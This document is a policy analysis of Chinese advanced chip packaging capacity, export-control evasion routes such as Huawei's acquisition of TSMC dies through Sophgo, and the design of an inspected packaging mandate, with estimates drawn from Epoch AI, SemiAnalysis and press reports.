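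SJ Semiconductor reported that core materials for multi-chip packaging were in tight supply in the first half of 2026, but did not say which ones. The AI boom has strained supplies of substrates and memory worldwide, so export controls may not have caused the shortage.

### Whether tighter controls could slow the expansion

US controls have focused on the factories that make advanced logic and memory dies. The 2023 version of the equipment rules left out plants that only assemble, package or test chips without changing their underlying technology. Some etching and deposition machines still need a license because of what they can do, even if the buyer wants them for packaging. Ordinary die bonders, grinders and dicing saws have generally faced fewer restrictions.

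For packaging, the Entity List therefore matters more than the equipment rules. American suppliers need a license to sell to SJ Semiconductor, which is on the list, but they can sell much of the same equipment to JCET without one. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also added the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, which made it harder for them to buy American components for their machines.

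SJ Semiconductor's history shows how little a listing can achieve alone. The company earned its first RMB 86 million from multi-chip packaging more than a year after it was listed, and it earned over 20 times as much in 2024. It may have received licenses, bought machines that fall outside US jurisdiction or found Chinese substitutes. The listing could still have raised its costs and slowed its growth, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

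Controls would have the greatest effect on plants that have not bought their machines yet. JCET's Shanghai plant and SJ Semiconductor's two new sites are at an early stage, and equipment usually arrives after the buildings are nearly finished. Restricting die bonders in early 2027 might therefore delay these plants, but it would affect lines that are already running much less. Packagers could respond by ordering early and storing the machines. SJ Semiconductor has the money to do this, since its share listing raised RMB 4.78 billion net.

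The United States could not restrict sales of advanced packaging equipment to China alone. The Netherlands and Japan would have to restrict sales by Besi and Disco, and other bonder suppliers have operations in Hong Kong and Singapore. If any large supplier remained free to sell, Chinese packagers would buy from it. Controls on spare parts and maintenance might work better, because even existing packaging lines need replacement parts, but they would also apply to many machines that package harmless chips.

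Tighter controls could slow expansion for a few years but leave China less dependent on foreign suppliers afterward. A packager that can buy a Japanese grinder has little reason to spend a year qualifying a Chinese one. Under a ban, packagers would have to buy from Hwatsing, Naura and AMEC and help them improve. Die bonders for stacked packages are the best target for controls, because the Chinese alternatives are weakest there.

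### Strong suit or bottleneck

There are several reasons to think packaging is a Chinese strength. Export controls limit Chinese designers' access to TSMC's best processes, so they make up some of the difference by joining several dies in one package. SJ Semiconductor calls multi-chip packaging the most practical way to build powerful chips with China's own manufacturing processes. China also has some of the world's largest OSATs, a skilled workforce and governments willing to fund new plants.

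Li (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, arguing that demand for AI chips is pushing China's bottleneck into packaging and testing. Liao's list of weaknesses supports this, since it includes interposer capacity, advanced substrates and experience with HBM. The rush to build new plants could also mean that existing ones are short of capacity.

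A shortage of packaging lines alone does not explain SJ Semiconductor's accounts. Total revenue was RMB 3.18 billion in the first half of 2025, RMB 3.34 billion in the second half and RMB 3.41 billion in the first half of 2026. In April, Huajin Securities relayed the company's forecast that first-quarter revenue would grow by 10 to 20 percent. Revenue for the whole half grew only 7.2 percent from a year earlier, so if the forecast was right, growth slowed in the second quarter. Meanwhile, the company was installing new machines, and it attributed part of its higher costs to depreciation and labor for the added capacity.

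A packager with more orders than it can handle would normally grow faster as it added machines. If it doesn't, lower prices could be hiding some growth in the number of wafers it processes, or new lines could still be starting up, but a shortage of something other than machines is at least as likely. The company reports that materials are scarce and warns that limited capacity for making advanced dies could reduce demand for its services.

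On this evidence, Chinese packagers know how to make large accelerator packages but cannot yet rely on getting enough parts to match TSMC's volume. More packaging lines would help only if supplies of logic dies, HBM and substrates also grew. If those supplies fall short, the plants due in 2028 could open with the spare capacity that a customer with dies from outside China would need.

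## Testing the routes around enrolled packagers

By controlling where they ship their wafers, foundries outside China could close most of the route that gave Huawei its TSMC dies. They could do less about a customer who lies to an enrolled packager, and nothing about accelerators that Chinese companies fabricate and package themselves.

### Foreign dies at an unenrolled packager

An evader on this route needs three things, all of which Huawei found: a foundry to make the dies, a company that can order them without raising suspicion, and a capable packager outside the mandate.

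TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Sophgo to the Entity List as one of 16 companies, two of them in Singapore.

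Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in which government officials say Huawei now has more than 2 million of the logic dies. CryptoRank relays a higher estimate from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who says Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from roughly $500 million worth of wafers bought through Sophgo.

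The higher count is the best available, though it reaches the public secondhand. It does not contradict the officials, who gave a minimum, and it fits the price. If a wafer cost about $10,000, a reasonable guess for TSMC's 7-nanometer process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers:

2.9 million dies ÷ 50,000 wafers = 58 dies per wafer

About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 58 good ones would be a plausible yield.

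CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the dies Huawei obtained as more than 2 million "chips", which makes the quantity sound larger than it was. Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies, so 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million accelerators. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, along with an older type of HBM. TSMC had sold Sophgo the dies without that memory, so someone else joined the two. SJ Semiconductor is the most likely candidate, given its size and its reported orders from Huawei, but no public record confirms that it did the work.

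#### Releasing wafers only to enrolled packagers

The obvious remedy is to require foundries to ship covered dies only to enrolled packagers, never to the customer. Under this wafer-release condition, TSMC would have had to send Sophgo's wafers to a company like ASE, which would have needed to see a package design and receive a supply of HBM. Sophgo could have tried to deceive ASE as well, but it would have been asking for finished accelerators, which are much easier to count and trace than loose dies.

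The condition would achieve little without two additions. An enrolled packager should pass loose dies only to another enrolled packager, because otherwise the customer could have the first one forward them to a packager that isn't enrolled. And when an order falls through, the packager should return the dies to the foundry rather than to the customer.

Very few companies would have to change what they do. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the advanced logic dies produced outside China, and TSMC already ships some wafers directly to ASE and SPIL. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on November 20 (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026), new TSMC guidance calls for closer checks on customers' packaging providers, shipping routes, parent companies and major shareholders.

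The harder problem is deciding which dies the condition covers. If it covered every advanced die, it would stop phone-chip designers from using ordinary packagers in China without improving security. A cutoff by die area would be simple to apply, but it has to be low. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to two of about 400 in its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, probably to get more working dies from each wafer. A cutoff of 500 would have covered the 910C's dies but not the Ascend 950's. Most phone processors are smaller than 150 square millimeters, so a cutoff around 200 might separate them from accelerator dies fairly well. A designer could still build an accelerator from many dies below the cutoff, but the package would be more difficult to make and the links between the dies would be slower.

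A release condition would not affect dies that have already left the foundry. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, so this route may soon close on its own. Foundries outside the scheme, above all SMIC, would remain a way around it. Customers could also still use a good cover story, but they would now have to convince an enrolled packager.

### A customer who misleads an enrolled packager

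Here the packager is honest and the paperwork is in order. The customer needs a believable company and product, and a packager that asks no further questions.

Some evidence suggests that this already happens. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which reported that packagers in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia helped restricted memory reach China by doing work for a customer who hid its purpose. As the trade site TechRadar pointed out, the investigation relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or company names. It makes a good case that the route exists, but it can't show whether enough memory moves through it to matter.

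Most of a packaging mandate's duties would be useless against such a customer, since every record at the plant would be true. Someone has to investigate the customer, and a government is better placed to do it. It can check who owns a newly founded company and whether the same people have placed orders at other foundries. The November 2026 US rule shifts some of this work to the government. ETNews reports that a transistor count no longer clears a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based in China, Russia or another country on the relevant US control lists, or in one of the five countries newly subject to accelerator licensing, such as Singapore. Such a designer now has to qualify through the US government's own vetting, or someone has to obtain an export license.

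The change had an immediate effect at TSMC, which told staff to halt affected Chinese orders on 16-nanometer and more advanced processes unless the customer had a US license, according to The Straits Times. Affected designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, the day the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify under what arrangement they had done so.

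Evaders will presumably move to countries the rule does not name. TSMC seems to expect this, since The Straits Times reports that TSMC's new checks extend to intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. A company that hides its real owner well enough could still pass as a Taiwanese or Dutch startup.

A mandate could add a check at the other end, by having inspectors visit some of the buyers after delivery. Suppose they visit the buyers of 5 percent of shipments, chosen at random. The chance that a front company gets through 20 shipments without a visit is:

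0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

So inspectors would probably find it, though perhaps only after most of the 20 shipments had gone out. They would find it sooner if they visited the buyers of every new customer's first few shipments, which would hardly affect established designers such as Nvidia. HBM makers could also help by asking for the names of the final product and its buyer before shipping memory for a customer they don't know.

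An evader could still sell real products to real buyers for a year before diverting anything. The mandate would then have to rely on other defenses, such as the new US license requirement for data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold, which works out to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

### A plant between two governments

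Tongfu, a Chinese company, has a plant in Penang that Malaysia inspects, and Amkor, an American company, has one in Shanghai that China inspects. An evader could use such a plant if either the owner's government or the host government wanted the work done, or at least didn't want to stop it.

There is no well-documented example of this route involving accelerators, so the case for worrying about it rests on similar disputes over simpler chips. In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, and Nexperia stopped sending wafers there. The plant handled most of the company's chips, and carmakers on three continents ran short. Within about a month, the plant had stopped following instructions from headquarters, after years of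 working for Nexperia.

If something similar happened at an enrolled accelerator plant, its owner or host would be left with trained staff, tuned machines and whatever parts were in stock. The parts are the easiest of these to limit. A line that processes 1,000 wafers per month and keeps a month's supply of dies and HBM could finish about 16,000 large accelerators after deliveries stopped, but only about 4,000 if it kept a week's supply. A mandate could therefore cap stocks at such plants and require foundries and HBM makers to stop deliveries automatically once a plant turns inspectors away. An automatic stop is better than leaving the decision to a government that may not want to make a diplomatic quarrel worse.

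Refusing to license plants in countries outside the scheme would be even simpler. It would disrupt little at the moment, because none of the six leading packagers outside China is known to join logic dies to HBM at a Chinese site. Amkor, for example, could keep packaging phone chips in Shanghai.

Chinese-owned plants in countries that join are a harder case because the host can inspect them but may not want to offend a large investor. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security is trying to counter that reluctance with its November rule, which lists actions the bureau might take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. That threat gives Malaysia a reason to inspect Tongfu carefully, but it may also make Malaysia less willing to report what it finds.

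American law could also reach some plants through their owners if a suspended rule were back in force. The "affiliates rule" of September 2025 extends Entity List restrictions to companies anywhere that are at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule would not cover the foreign plants of JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, because none of the three is known to be on the list.

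This route is the least urgent. It would become more serious if a Chinese-owned plant in Southeast Asia installed a line for joining HBM. The regulator should learn of such a line from equipment orders and HBM deliveries.

### Accelerators that are Chinese throughout

A release condition, a customer check and a stop on deliveries all depend on a foreign company refusing to supply something, so they cannot stop an accelerator with logic dies from SMIC, memory from a Chinese maker and a package from SJ Semiconductor. China already makes such accelerators, though fewer than its total output suggests.

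Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expects the same number. Older figures were lower. Particle's *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for only 800,000 accelerators with two dies each.

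Epoch AI builds its total from the memory that Huawei could get for each model:

| Model | Memory | Units in 2026 | Could foreign companies stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | No |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | No, the parts are already in China |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | No |
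| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | Partly |

About 990,000 of these 1.5 million Huawei accelerators could be entirely Chinese-made. Each of those has roughly half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s. All 1.5 million equal about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's total output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, though the uncertainty range extends to about 6 percent.

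The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If CXMT is behind schedule, some of the 240,000 accelerators either do not exist or contain foreign memory.

Other Chinese companies also design accelerators, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, and there is no equally careful estimate of their output. The assumptions behind the Huawei figure allow a partial one. Epoch AI gives Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT makes. Huawei therefore gets 0.85 of CXMT's output in total, and everyone else gets 0.25:

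240,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 71,000 accelerators

The others could make that many with Chinese HBM if their designs used as much memory as Huawei's. Their true output is higher because they also have stockpiled memory, and some could get dies from TSMC until November.

#### What holds production back

Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. The best evidence is the 950PR, because Huawei would have little reason to give half of its accelerators slower memory if it could get enough HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose to aim this model at the first stage of answering a prompt, which depends less on memory speed, and to save its HBM for work that needs it.

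Logic dies are less scarce and are not the current limit, though they may well be the next one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. Huawei needs about 3 million for 1.5 million accelerators, or at most 15 percent of that capacity. But SMIC has other customers for those lines, including Huawei's phone business, and SJ Semiconductor has warned investors that a lack of advanced dies could hurt it.

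Packaging looks roughly sufficient. If 16 accelerators fit on each interposer wafer and 95 percent of them survive packaging, the work for 1.5 million comes to:

1,500,000 ÷ (16 × 12 × 0.95) ≈ 8,200 wafers per month

This falls within the range of 3,000 to 9,000 that SJ Semiconductor's revenue implies. The real requirement is probably lower, because the dies in the 950 are small and more than 16 packages should fit on a wafer. One estimate is based on memory supply and the other on company accounts, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. It also suggests that SJ Semiconductor did not have much unused capacity in 2026.

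Packaging will matter more as Huawei's designs change. The company plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2) would have to come mostly from putting more silicon in each package. Fewer of these larger packages would fit on a wafer, and each failure would waste more parts. If SJ Semiconductor cannot join that much silicon at a good yield, packaging could replace memory as the limit on China's best accelerators, even while plenty of packaging capacity remained for simpler ones.

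Foreign governments can slow this route, mainly by restricting memory and packaging equipment, but they cannot close it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM alone. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent.

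### Bringing China into the mandate

Only an agreement with China would put these accelerators under the mandate. Nothing public suggests that one is close, so what follows is a sketch of the terms it would need.

China would first declare every plant that can join large logic dies to each other or to memory. The list would start with SJ Semiconductor's plant in Jiangyin, followed by any capable lines at JCET, Tongfu, Huatian, Union Semiconductor and Silicon Integrity. This definition must not depend on HBM, or half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators would fall outside the agreement from the first day. China would also have to declare SMIC's advanced fabs and the HBM lines at CXMT and XMC, because otherwise inspectors would have no outside figures to compare with the packagers' books.

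Existing stocks would be a problem from the start. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Samsung and SK hynix know how many they sold, but nobody has a reliable count of how many Huawei has used or how many more arrived illegally. Inspectors would have to accept a declared opening balance that they could only partly check. The problem would shrink as the old stacks are used up or become obsolete.

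#### Inspectors and the problem of low yields

Resident inspectors would watch the lines and witness the destruction of scrap. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for leave. Two posts at each of six plants would therefore take about 60 inspectors. Two governments could easily afford this, and the hard part would be getting permission.

Reconciling dies with packages would be harder in China than in Taiwan, because SMIC discards more dies. Suppose SMIC makes 6 million Ascend dies a year, declares that half work, and sends those 3 million to packagers. If the true yield were 52 percent, it would have 120,000 good dies among its declared rejects, enough for 60,000 accelerators. A two-point gap would stand out at a foundry with a steady yield of 90 percent, but SMIC is still learning to run these processes, so its yield varies by more than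 that for ordinary reasons.

Inspectors would therefore have to test some of the rejects. In this example 4 percent of the declared rejects work (120,000 of 3 million), so a random sample of 100 would include at least one good die about 98 percent of the time. But the tests would need SMIC's equipment and Huawei's test program, and both companies would regard this as handing over trade secrets. A cheaper method would be to have a witness watch the declared rejects being crushed. SMIC would then gain no working dies by understating its yield, provided that nobody could remove a die between the tester and the crusher.

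#### What China might ask for

China would surely want the same access in return. The six packagers outside China have at least 11 sites for this work, so equal treatment would mean about 110 Chinese inspectors, many of them inside TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Taiwan's government seems very unlikely to agree to that, and Beijing seems very unlikely to accept an arrangement that treats Taiwan as an ordinary foreign country. Both governments might accept inspectors from third countries who work for an international body.

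China might also want protection from the inspectors' findings. Anyone who walks through SJ Semiconductor's plant can see which foreign machines it uses and work out who supplied them, and US officials could use that information to tighten their controls. An inspectorate would have to keep such details confidential and report only counts and violations, but Chinese companies might not trust it to do so.

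A security component would be much harder to negotiate than having inspectors count packages, which doesn't require putting anything inside a Chinese data center. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. CSIS treats the episode as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can provoke, and it happened before any law required them.

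HBM is probably the most valuable thing that other countries could offer. Stan reports that a Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. One broker's price is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the shortage. If the agreement let Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sell 2 million stacks a year to declared Chinese plants, that would be enough for 250,000 accelerators at eight stacks each, about as many as Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026. In exchange, inspectors would get a memory count from companies outside China, and smugglers would lose many of their customers.

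The United States would give up its strongest lever over Chinese output in exchange for visibility into that output. The value of this trade depends on whether the aim is to keep China behind or to verify limits that both sides have accepted. The lever weakens every year that CXMT expands, which is a reason to offer the trade sooner.

#### Noticing an undeclared line

At a 95 percent yield, a line that makes 100,000 accelerators a year needs only about 550 wafers per month and would fit in part of an ordinary factory building. Satellites would be of little use in finding it because the building wouldn't have to look unusual, so inspectors would do better to look for what the line consumes.

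HBM is the best clue to an undeclared line for now. Chinese makers will produce enough of it in 2026 for roughly 310,000 accelerators, including Huawei's. An undeclared line making 100,000 accelerators would use almost a third of that supply, which inspectors at CXMT could hardly miss. The clue will weaken as supply grows. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. HBM is no help in finding a line that makes accelerators like the 950PR, which use memory that factories also buy in bulk for many other products.

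Inspectors would then depend on tracking the logic dies. At two per accelerator, the line would need 200,000 dies a year, from either SMIC's declared output or a hidden fab. A fab is much harder to hide than a packaging line because it needs far more machines, power and specialized staff. This is one reason to place inspectors at SMIC even in an agreement that is nominally about packaging.

The finished accelerators might also reveal a hidden packaging line. They have to run somewhere, and an inspector who finds a chip without a registry entry in a Chinese data center has evidence that someone packaged it outside the scheme. A laboratory that bought such a chip and took it apart, as TechInsights did with the 910B, would also have evidence. Former employees and purchasing records exposed many hidden weapons programs before any inspector arrived, and an agreement could encourage people to report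 violations by protecting those who do.

Each of these clues could fail to reveal a large undeclared line in a given year. Together they would make it risky to run one for several years, but they would probably miss one that ran for a few months.

### Whether a mandate is worth having without China

Critics argue that hardware rules burden the companies that obey them and don't affect the rest. CSIS makes a version of this argument about the Chip Security Act. It expects foreign customers to distrust American chips with built-in enforcement features and to turn to suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to put encryption hardware with government-held keys into consumer devices. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without the chip.

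The comparison is weaker for a packaging mandate. A French or Israeli designer would still need logic dies from TSMC or one of the few other advanced foundries, and would still need one of the same six packagers to package them, so the mandate would apply to its accelerators as it does to Nvidia's. China would be the only large supplier outside the mandate, but Huawei's best accelerator does half the arithmetic of an H100, and Huawei cannot make enough of them to meet Chinese demand. Few buyers outside China could switch before 2028.

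The argument has more force within China. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in its own chip companies. If Chinese leaders saw a mandate as another American restriction, it would strengthen the case for that spending, although they already seem persuaded.

The reply to the critics is that a mandate without China would still cover most of the world's production. How much depends on the unit. Taking only Nvidia and Huawei in 2026:

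| | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 80% |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 96% |

Adding Google, AMD and Amazon would raise the covered share, and adding Cambricon and other Chinese designers would lower it, probably by less. Computing power is the better measure because it determines what someone can do with the chips. By that measure, the reply is correct by a wide margin and likely to stay so for the rest of the decade.

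But a small share of a fast-growing total can be a large amount. Epoch AI roughly calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia produces in 2026. If some dangerous use of AI requires a fixed amount of computing power, China will pass that amount a few years later than others, whatever its share of the world total.

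The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. Attestation, registration and refusal cost packagers little and are worth having even without China, because they would let governments see where most new computing power goes and help them trace diverted chips. A security component that restricts what accelerators can do is harder to justify without China, because customers of the six packagers would pay for it and accept its limits while Chinese developers would do neither. Governments could reasonably develop that component now and require it only once China has agreed to do the same.
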